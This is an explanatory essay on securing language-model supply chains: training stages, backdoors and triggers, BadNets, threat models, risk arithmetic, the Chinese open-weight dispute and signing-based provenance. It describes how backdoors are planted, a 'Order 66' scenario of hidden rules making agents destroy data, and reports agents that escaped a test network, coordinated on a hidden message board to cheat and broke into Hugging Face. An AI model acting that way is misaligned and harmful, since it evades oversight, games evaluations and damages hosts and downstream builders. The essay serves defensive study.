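# Building trustworthy models when every upstream ingredient might be compromised

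## What goes into a model, and what a backdoor is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly everything it does depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the model's output resembles the examples it trains on. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so few organisations do it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put the final training run of a mid-sized model with 32 billion weights at 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, or about $2.75 million, excluding the research that led up to it. Most builders download somebody else's finished weights and adapt them. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traces 90.1% of 109,211 published models back to 161 originals.

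An upstream ingredient is anything made by someone else that goes into a model or the system that runs it. The biggest is usually the base weights, the parameters of the already trained model that a builder starts from. Datasets, model files, code and tools are also ingredients, as are adapters, small sets of added weights that change a base model's behaviour (the usual form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). Someone may have tampered with any of these. A builder can check ordinary software by reading its source code, but can learn very little from reading a model's several billion weights. For this reason, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, a risk guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, calls models "binary black boxes".

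Suppose a small team wants a coding agent, a model that reads a company's code, edits it and runs commands. The team can't afford to train a model from scratch, so it picks one with open weights, meaning weights that the maker has published for download. It trains the model further on a public set of programming questions and answers, and adds an adapter that a stranger has published for the company's main programming language. To save on hardware, it runs a copy of the model that somebody else has compressed. Then it installs several tool packages for tasks such as searching files and running tests. The team has met none of the people who made these components and has no particular reason to distrust them.

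### From raw text to a working agent

Training happens in stages. The Olmo 3 models are a good guide to these stages because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for each one. Makers of open-weight models commonly publish only the finished model.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code from GitHub, mathematical text and Wikipedia. This upstream ingredient was written by a vast number of people, any of whom could have written something to influence a future model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that an attacker may need to poison only a small portion of the data. A shorter stage called midtraining follows, which strengthens mathematics, code and reasoning. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, including worked reasoning generated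 by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. A final stage trains the model on long documents so that it can handle long inputs.

The pretrained model continues text well but is unreliable at doing what a user asks. All later training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees requests paired with good replies and learns to produce the replies. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million of these pairs for their larger model. A third were mathematics problems from a single public collection, and two outside models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the replies. A model trained on such replies also picks up habits of the models that wrote them. The Olmo team filtered out replies that mentioned other developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, presumably because they had found some of each. Such a filter catches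 only what somebody thought to look for. The coding team's public question set is also used at this stage, so whatever models wrote its answers indirectly influence the new model.

Preference training shows the model better and worse replies to the same request and pushes it towards the better ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classic version, in which people rank several replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the first model trains to score well with the reward model. The upstream ingredient in that version is the judgement of many raters. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the raters with two Qwen3 models. For each of 200,000 requests, they took the good reply from a strong model and the bad one from a model about a fiftieth of its size, so this stage again depended on another company's models.

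In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For the Olmo models that reason step by step before they answer, the set had about 105,000 tasks, mostly from public collections. Small programs checked the mathematics, test cases checked the code, and a Qwen3 model graded open-ended conversation. These graders are ingredients too, because a model trained against faulty tests learns to pass the faulty tests. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with AMD hardware, lists the same training stages in the same order, so the whole sequence is still current.

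Packaging turns the weights into files that other people can run. Someone saves the weights in one of several formats and often compresses them by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Someone may also fold in an adapter or merge two models into one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) lists quantization and merging, along with further training, among the methods behind published models. The package also includes a chat template, a short script that lays out the conversation before it reaches the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrates that the template can hold a backdoor outside the weights. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), different teams typically handle each stage and keep the model in separate storage between stages. An insider with access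 to one of those stores could change the weights without taking part in training. The coding team's adapter and its compressed copy are both introduced during packaging.

The last ingredient is the connection to tools. A model on its own only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and feeds the results back to the model. In a coding agent, this software can run a harmful command that the model has written. NIST counts third-party plugins among the new dependencies that AI adds to ordinary software.

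### Backdoor, trigger, payload

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves, but an attacker who has the weights can also change them directly. A jailbreak differs from a backdoor in that it exploits a weakness nobody intended, in a model that may contain no backdoor.

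Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, and the model learns to ignore wrong suggestions, so a user who asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito still gets Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, however, Khilar puts "Quartz ledger" before the question and changes the reply to agree with the user, right or wrong. The trained model still answers Lima unless the question starts with "Quartz ledger", in which case it answers Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement is the payload.

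Two rates describe how well a backdoor works:

- attack success rate = triggered inputs on which the payload appears ÷ all triggered inputs
- false trigger rate = untriggered inputs on which the payload appears ÷ all untriggered inputs

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines attack success in this way and pairs it with clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. *BadLingual* (2025) calls the false trigger rate the "false rejection rate", and other papers call it the false positive rate. An attacker wants attack success near 100% and false triggers near zero, since a backdoor that activates at random is likely to attract attention.

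### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about capitals, and in each one the user suggests a wrong answer. A clean model would get 88% of them right, about the same as Khilar's models. Suppose also that the backdoored model has an attack success rate of 100% and a false trigger rate of 0%.

| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions as written | 880 correct | 880 correct |
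| The same questions with the trigger phrase in front | 880 correct | 0 correct |

The models differ enormously, but only in a test that nobody can write without knowing the phrase.

A little algebra makes the point general. Let *c* be the clean accuracy, *a* the attack success rate, *f* the false trigger rate, and *q* the share of benchmark questions that happen to contain the trigger. If the payload always counts as a wrong answer, and goes off as often on hard questions as on easy ones, the expected score is

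*c* × [(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *q*(1 − *a*)].

When the benchmark lacks the trigger, *q* is zero and the score is *c*(1 − *f*). This formula doesn't include the attack success rate, so the score gives no information about it. Even if one of the thousand questions did contain the trigger, the backdoored model's expected score would only fall from 880 to about 879, which nobody would notice from the total alone.

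Finding a trigger by trying every possible phrase is impractical. Khilar's trigger is four tokens long, counting its colon, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 185,000 years. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because near-variants of a trigger may also set it off and there are cleverer searches than blind guessing, but it explains why ordinary testing does not find the phrase.

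Measured backdoors come close to the ideal figures. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests backdoors that send a user's data out through tool calls, using 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary ones for each set-up. The attack success rate exceeded 94% in every set-up. Backdoors with one-word triggers produced the payload on about 1% of ordinary queries, and those with two-word triggers did so on 0.2% to 0.3%. Scores on MT-Bench, a general conversation benchmark, fell by less than 1%. In the thousand-question test above, a false trigger rate of 0.3% would make two or three correct answers wrong, while random variation in which questions the benchmark contains typically shifts a score of 880 by about ten in either direction.

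Poisoning meant to degrade a model's overall performance is easier to catch than a backdoor, which doesn't change the standard accuracy figures. NIST notes that this kind of poisoning can usually be detected because it causes a large drop in those figures.

The coding team's benchmark may also fail to detect the payload. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against test cases, so if the payload is a working program with a security hole, it passes whether or not the trigger is present. An attacker can also target the benchmark directly. OWASP describes a scenario in which someone tunes a popular model to score highly on safety tests, gives it a few narrowly targeted triggers, and publishes it for people who trust the scores. I would not treat the team's benchmark results as evidence for or against a backdoor.

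### BadNets and the model supply chain

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined what could go wrong when a user downloads an image classifier or pays someone else to train one. NIST credits the paper with the first backdoor poisoning attack. It starts with a hypothetical design in which one network classifies the image, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer chooses between their answers. A real attacker cannot add a second network, because the user specifies the architecture. Instead, the attacker trains the user's network on poisoned data to find weights that make it do both jobs.

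Their first test used handwritten digits, with a bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of the image as the trigger. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell, while the network assigned the attacker's label to more than 99% of images with the trigger. Gu and colleagues concluded that "validation testing alone" could not detect the attack. In a test on street signs, a small sticker made the network classify over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network without the backdoor. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

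They then retrained the last layers of the street-sign network on clean Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded it might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the sticker. For a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%, so part of the backdoor had survived the retraining. NIST cites later work in which backdoors also survive safety training.

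The phrase "model supply chain" comes from the same paper, by analogy with physical goods. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a leading source of pretrained models, with 39 available. A listing could include a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that lets a downloader check whether the file has changed. Twenty-two of the linked pages had no hash. One popular model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guessed that the owner had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. They are probably right, but a real substitution could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

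Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the main site for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) arranged 1.86 million of the site's models into family trees linking each model to its fine-tuned versions, and found large families of very uneven size. Most lines of descent are only one or two generations long, but the longest in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* runs to 40. According to a later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. The third-largest source of derivatives in that report, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed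 copies of other people's models, much like the copy the coding team downloaded.

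## Listing who could have tampered with what

The coding team's first task is to write a threat model, which lists who could attack the system, what each attacker could change, and what the team would notice if they did. The team can use the list to decide which checks are worth running and to see where no good check exists, but they can't tell from it whether anyone has tampered with anything.

| Ingredient | Who can alter it | What they must know | What they control | What a check could see |
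|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone whose pages a crawler collects | Roughly which sites end up in training sets | A few documents among billions | Suspicious documents, if the model's maker publishes the data |
| Fine-tuning data | Contributors, maintainers, makers of the models that wrote the answers | The format, and who is likely to use the set | Whole pairs of requests and replies | Every example, though a bad one may look ordinary |
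| Base weights | The maker, or an insider with access to its storage | How to add a behaviour without spoiling the rest | Every weight; the maker also controls the documentation | Whether the file has changed since release, but not what an unknown trigger does |
| Adapter | Its author | Which base model it attaches to | A small set of added weights | Which parts of the model it changes, and its behaviour on the prompts tried |
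| Compressed copy | Whoever compressed or hosts it | The file format | Every weight in the copy | Differences from a fresh compression of the original |
| Chat template | Whoever packaged the model | How the template lays out a conversation | Text that reaches the model | All of it, since it is a short script |
| Training and loading code | Library maintainers, or anyone who takes over their accounts | Ordinary programming | Anything the builder's machine can do | Source code and known flaws |
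| Tools | Package authors, and anyone whose text a tool fetches | Which actions the agent can take | What the model reads and what its commands do | Code and network traffic |

The ingredients with the most influence over the model tend to be the hardest to check. An attacker in one row can also reach another. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a compromised Python package could silently modify training data, so someone can poison a dataset without contributing to it. OWASP describes a real attack through the code row, in which model developers downloaded a malware-infected component of the PyTorch machine-learning library.

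### Ranking the attackers

A stranger who posts text on the web has the least power. A page of 1,000 tokens is about one six-billionth of the text that Olmo 3 trained on. The stranger doesn't know whether a crawler will collect the page or a filter will remove it, and may wait months to find out whether the attack worked.

A contributor to a fine-tuning dataset writes both sides of each pair, so they can put a trigger in the request and a payload in the reply. Fine-tuning sets are also much smaller than pretraining sets, so each bad pair makes up a larger share of the data. If the team's public question set has 50,000 pairs, 500 bad ones make up 1% of it. The contributor cannot control the base model, the training settings or the rest of the data.

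An adapter author writes the weights and can test them before anyone else sees the adapter, measuring the attack success rate and the false trigger rate and adjusting the training until both look good. Whether an attacker writes weights or supplies only data also affects whether removal of the backdoor can be guaranteed.

The developer of the base weights has the most power to tamper, because it can freely set any weight in the model. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) points out that this developer also controls the evaluation and the provenance records. Much of the evidence a builder would use to judge the model therefore comes from the party under suspicion.

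People who compress, convert, merge or host models rank just below. They can also replace every weight, but the original usually remains available for comparison. OWASP cites a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which an attacker uses a merging or conversion service to put malware into a public model. Tool authors don't fit in this ranking, because they control no weights but may be able to run code on the team's machines.

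This list ranks attackers by power, but the less powerful ones are, to some extent, more likely to attack, because almost anyone can post a web page. Few organisations can release a popular base model, and those that do have a reputation to lose.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose the team depends on six outside ingredients: the base weights, the question set, the adapter, the compressed copy, a loading library and a search tool. Suppose also that each has a 2% chance of containing something malicious, and that the six are independent. The agent is free of tampering only if all six are, so with *n* ingredients and a chance *p* for each,

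chance of at least one bad ingredient = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11.4%.

If each of six suppliers has a 2% risk of being compromised, each looks quite safe, but the risk that at least one is compromised is about 11%. Securing a single ingredient barely helps, since halving the adapter's risk lowers the total only to 10.5%. Getting the total below 1% would require a risk of about 0.17% for each ingredient. With twenty ingredients at 2% each, the total is 33%.

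The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the rate for base weights. There is a measured rate for agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. Matsuoka cites a study that examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. At that rate, six ingredients carry a total risk of just under 1%. The rate doesn't apply to the other rows, because the study may have missed some malicious skills and a skill is easier to write than a convincing backdoored model.

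Independence is the weaker assumption. Suppose all six ingredients come from one website, and 1 of each ingredient's 2 percentage points of risk comes from the chance that somebody breaks into the site and alters everything on it. Each ingredient is exactly as risky as before, but the combined figures change:

| | Independent | Shared host |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the six is bad | 11.4% | 6.9% |
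| Two particular ingredients are both bad | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 99 |
| All six are bad | 1 in 16 billion | 1 in 100 |

Sharing a host lowers the chance of at least one bad ingredient, because failures tend to happen together. It also makes ingredients far more likely to fail at the same time, which matters if the team relies on one to catch a fault in another, such as a downloaded scanner that inspects a downloaded model. If the team's 2% estimate left out the host, the chance of at least one bad ingredient is 12.3%.

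In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test network during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, the main host. By Matsuoka's account, they uploaded malicious dataset configurations, ran their own code on a production system and collected cloud credentials. They also created access tokens that could write to source code, but other controls prevented the most dangerous uses of those tokens. Investigators found no altered model, dataset or package among those that Hugging Face distributes to the public. The intrusion was therefore a near miss for downstream builders, but it makes it hard to defend the assumption that there is no risk of a host-wide compromise.

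Shared ancestry has the same effect. Olmo 3, for instance, relied on Qwen models at all three stages of post-training. A builder who starts from Qwen weights, trains on Qwen-generated answers and grades the results with Qwen has three entries in the table but only one supplier. According to a figure cited in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base model. A backdoor in a popular ancestor could reach thousands of otherwise unconnected builders.

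### Attacks split between ingredients

The sum treats each ingredient as good or bad by itself, but some attacks need two ingredients. Suppose the team's base model has a backdoor that makes it leak passwords when it sees a certain phrase. The phrase never appears in testing, so the model passes. Months later, the search tool returns a web page that contains the phrase and triggers the backdoor. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the tool, because its code is clean and its output is ordinary text.

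Matsuoka builds a threat analysis around the separation between a hidden rule and its trigger, which can come from different people at different times. Whoever uses the trigger may have discovered a backdoor that someone else planted. The rule can be stored in the model's weights or in an agent's saved memory, startup instructions or installed skills. The worst case in the analysis is a single signal that makes many agents delete files and backups at once. Matsuoka calls it "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its commanders.

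A large-scale disaster requires six conditions: a hidden rule exists, it survives until needed, something triggers it, the agent has permission to act, a valuable target is within reach, and detection and recovery fail. Preventing any one of these prevents the disaster. The attack must also reach many agents, which can happen in three ways: the rule comes with a shared download and is triggered later, the rule enters agents' memories after release and is triggered later, or infected agents pass the attack to each other. Scanning downloaded models blocks only the first route.

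The evidence for the separate steps is much better than the evidence for the whole chain:

| Step | Evidence that Matsuoka cites | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hides a rule in an agent's memory | Average attack success above 80% across three kinds of agent | Demonstrated in the laboratory |
| Outside content triggers a rule in the weights | Poisoned agents obeyed triggers in web pages; success above 85% in the reported tests | Demonstrated in the laboratory |
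| Agents infect one another | One message led to a full infection in 63% of trials on an isolated network | Demonstrated in the laboratory |
| Strangers publish malicious add-ons | The 157 malicious skills | Found in public registries |
| One signal makes many agents destroy data together | No public case as of 5 August 2026 | Conjecture |

Multiplying these success rates doesn't give the probability of the whole chain, because each comes from a different system in which researchers had arranged the other conditions. Matsuoka makes the same point about grades of evidence, arguing that several real incidents that each cover part of a path don't count as a real incident of the whole path.

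The analysis also uses invented inputs to calculate how an infection might spread. An infected agent of a well-connected type infects 0.75 others of its own type on average, and one of a more isolated type infects 0.45 of its own. Both figures are below one, so neither group could sustain an outbreak alone. But each infected connected agent also infects 0.40 isolated ones on average, and each infected isolated agent infects 0.55 connected ones. The infection sustains itself if the product of these two cross-infection rates exceeds the product of the amounts by which the within-group rates fall below one. It does so here, because 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 is more than (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.14. The result is not a forecast, but it supports checking the connections between systems as well as the systems themselves.

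The two standard risk lists cover combinations of risks less well. The Coalition for Secure AI goes through data, models, applications and infrastructure in turn, first for organisations that make models and then for those that use them. It includes parts that a builder could easily forget, such as the proportions of each data source used in training, the evaluation software, and the filters around a finished model. It notes that a weakness at any stage can spread through the whole system, but it treats the threats and remedies under each heading separately.

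OWASP's list is shorter and closer to actual incidents. It includes fake copies of withdrawn models, hijacked supplier accounts, and 116 Android apps whose models could be swapped for tampered ones, along with legal risks from licences and privacy terms. Its attack scenarios typically start from one bad component, such as a malicious adapter added to a sound model. Both lists are useful for filling in the rows of a threat model. The team then has to compare the rows in pairs and ask what one could supply to the other.

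### The dispute over Chinese open weights

For many builders, the base weights are the most contentious row because the popular choices are Chinese. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report comparing Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash estimates that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take six months. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the report's twelve recommendations, including an inventory of AI components, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on them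 in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions.

None of the report's five headline findings is a backdoor. The closest is that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is true of any model. Much of the case concerns economic dependence and the copying of American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) jointly issued a September advisory on copying, which the committees drew on. For a builder, the chairmen's most useful point is that people can adapt and rename a model and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

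Objections to the investigation began before the report appeared. In August, Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the investigation politically driven. That month, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarised reporting by Viola Zhou of Rest of World, who found no publicly documented backdoor in any major Chinese model. A contributor to Just Security rejected both a ban and indifference, and wanted the government to gather evidence about the risks. Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, as the committees themselves accept, but it does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

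Tests of code security provide the closest thing to evidence of tampering. Luria, writing for Hirundo, which sells modified models, reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for "a US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. As of 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication of this result and no response from the Qwen team. The general pattern has more support than the 19% figure. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, in which four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for users who presented themselves as US government staff.

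A difference of this kind is a real security problem, but it makes a poor backdoor. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that in tests by the security company CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and politically sensitive details in the request raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. As a backdoor, it would have a false trigger rate of about 19% and an attack success rate below 30%. The deliberately planted data-leaking backdoors described earlier had success rates above 94% and false trigger rates of about 1% or less. A side effect of political training would explain the weak, imprecise pattern more naturally, and Luria reports that removing the political training from Qwen3-Coder also closed the gap. A patient attacker might still prefer a weak effect because it is deniable, so we can't determine intent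 from these tests.

The lack of a documented backdoor is only slightly reassuring. If a model has a 2% chance of containing one, and the checks so far would have caught a tenth of such backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.8%. Matsuoka is right not to treat national origin as evidence, but a builder may still reasonably assign a higher starting risk to a supplier whose government could compel it to cooperate. If the team puts the base model's risk at 5% instead of 2%, its total for six ingredients rises from 11.4% to 14.1%. Most of that risk would remain even if the team switched to a base model it could trust completely, because the other five ingredients still add up to 9.6%.

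### Thompson's compiler

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns readable source code into a binary, the form a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, and an existing compiler usually compiles the next version. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He then made it recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into any new compiler it produced. After that, he could delete the alterations from the source. Anyone who read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong, yet every new compiler would carry the attack.

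David Wheeler published a countermeasure in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, and gave a formal proof of it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It works in three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting binary differs from the suspect one, but it should do what the source describes.
2. Use that new binary to compile the same source again.
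3. Compare the output, byte for byte, with the suspect binary.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and was built from its own source, the two files should be identical. A match shows that the binary contains nothing the source doesn't, provided the second compiler lacks the same malicious code and compiling the same source always gives the same output. Wheeler tried the method on GCC, a widely used compiler, and also used it to detect an attack deliberately planted in a Lisp compiler.

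The closest equivalent for a model would be to train it again from the same data and code on independent equipment. Few makers publish the data. Even when they do, as with Olmo 3, a second run would cost millions of dollars, while recompiling a compiler is cheap. Two runs would probably not match even without tampering, because parallel chips vary the order of arithmetic and the resulting small differences grow during training. The team would then have to decide whether the differences came from tampering, which it can't do by reading the weights.

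A perfect match between two training runs would prove less than a match does for a compiler. Wheeler's method shows that a compiler's binary agrees with its source, which people can then read. A model's source includes trillions of tokens of text, too much to check by reading. If that text is poisoned, a second run would reproduce the backdoor even if nobody tampered with the run, and the comparison would pass.

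Thompson's attack copies itself in full each time the compiler runs, but a backdoor in a model's weights may not survive later training, which helps the builder. In *BadNets*, retraining weakened the street-sign backdoor but did not remove it.

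## Checking where model weights came from

The coding team can't learn much by reading its base weights, but it can collect evidence about their history. Provenance is evidence of who made an ingredient, from what, and whether it has changed since. The team first wants to know whether its file is the one the supplier published. Then it wants to know whether the model descends from its claimed parent, and whether the declared data and code produced it.

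### Is this the file the supplier published?

The simplest check uses a hash, a file fingerprint that many listings in the Caffe Model Zoo lacked. The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the team's download matches the one the supplier published, the file hasn't changed since the supplier hashed it.

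If the team gets the published hash from the same web page as the weights, someone who can replace the weights can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature deals with this problem. The supplier signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder on the host can swap the file but can't sign the replacement in the supplier's name.

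*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool for checking where model weights came from. Staff from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer lead the project, which is part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A large model is usually a folder of many files, so the tool hashes each file and signs the whole list. Verification therefore fails even if an attacker changes only the chat template and leaves the weights alone. According to OpenSSF, the tool handles models of any format and size, and suppliers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or the Sigstore service.

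Sigstore spares suppliers from guarding a private key for years. It works in four steps:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a fresh key to that identity and expires within minutes.
3. The signer signs the list of hashes and throws the key away.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and the time to a public log.

The log is a tree of hashes, in which each entry above the bottom row is the hash of the two below it. Changing any old record would change the hash at the top, so the log's operator can't alter records unnoticed once other people have saved the top hash. Checking that a signature is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. A supplier can also search the log for signatures under its name that it never made, which would suggest that somebody has taken over its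 account.

To verify a model, the team enters the signature, the identity it expects and the identity provider, as the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. The team has to get the expected identity from a reliable source, because if it copies the identity from an impostor's page, the impostor's signature will pass. An insider could also change the weights before anyone signs them, and the signature would still pass. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore goes too far in describing a successful check as confirming that the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators".

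Signatures also don't carry over to altered copies. Compressing a model changes every weight file, so the team can't check a compressed copy against the original's signature. The simplest solution is to download the signed original and compress it themselves, so they don't have to trust a stranger to do it.

A bill of materials lists what went into a piece of software. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets, so a supplier can record a base model, its training data and their licences. In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that these formats describe a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. A supplier can sign the list, but a signature only shows who wrote the entries. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims to build tamper-proof records of this kind. Even an unverified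 list can help a company find every system that used a dataset later found to be bad.

| Record | What a successful check establishes | A bad model that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches one that somebody hashed earlier | One whose attacker replaced the published hash too |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key or account signed this file | One that an insider altered before signing |
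| Public log | The signature existed by a certain time, where its owner could see it | One signed from a stolen account whose owner never looked |
| Bill of materials | What its author declared | One with an ingredient missing from the list |

None of these records shows how a model behaves. Khilar's capital-city model could have a valid hash, signature and log entry and a complete bill of materials, and it would still answer Quito whenever the question started with "Quartz ledger".

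### Intruders and impostors on the host

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows why a signature should not depend on the host. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit software flaws. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had set up a message board inside a shared package store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

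In the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. Their account is probably the better one, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. However, they left most of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. On either account, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not trying to poison anyone's model.

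The agents took over a third party's computing sandbox and used it to upload the malicious dataset configurations that let them into Hugging Face's systems. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to process real attack commands, so it relied on another upstream ingredient, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, to analyse the logs.

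Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) states that the company had verified its software packages and container images as clean. For public models, datasets and hosted applications, it reported only "no evidence of tampering", a weaker assurance. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark.

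A builder can check its own files without relying on Hugging Face's assurances. If the coding team had recorded the hash of its base weights before 9 July, it could download the weights again and compare hashes. A team that arrived later could check the weights against the supplier's signature, provided the supplier keeps the signing key off Hugging Face.

Impersonating a supplier takes much less skill than breaking into a host. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered. Starting in September 2026, someone used seven accounts to publish 31 malicious repositories disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. Hugging Face removed the first batch, and 19 more appeared within days. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model,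 only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The site's automatic scanners missed the script. The number of victims is unknown because a download does not necessarily lead to an infection. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

Popularity is poor evidence of authenticity. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although The Hacker News (2026) reported suspicions that somebody had inflated the numbers. Fakes are also getting easier to produce. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a password-stealing imitation of a Llama model that an AI agent built and uploaded in November. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day.

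A model downloaded under the correct name may still be the wrong file. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker can register the name of a model author's deleted account and upload a harmful model under the original model's name. Any program that still downloads the model by name then fetches the attacker's file. The team can prevent this by recording the exact version and hash of each download in its own code, so that a substituted file causes an error.

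### Was this model derived from that one?

Suppose the adapter's author claims to have built it for a Qwen model, but the team's copy of that model has a new name and no documentation. Comparing hashes won't identify the copy if anyone has fine-tuned it, so the team needs a lineage test, a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another.

The best tests use the weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations whose results the layer combines. The order of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with the weights leading into and out of them doesn't change the model's output. Training starts from random weights, so the seventh unit in one model has no special relationship to the seventh unit in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so the seventh unit of a fine-tuned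 model still resembles the seventh unit of its parent.

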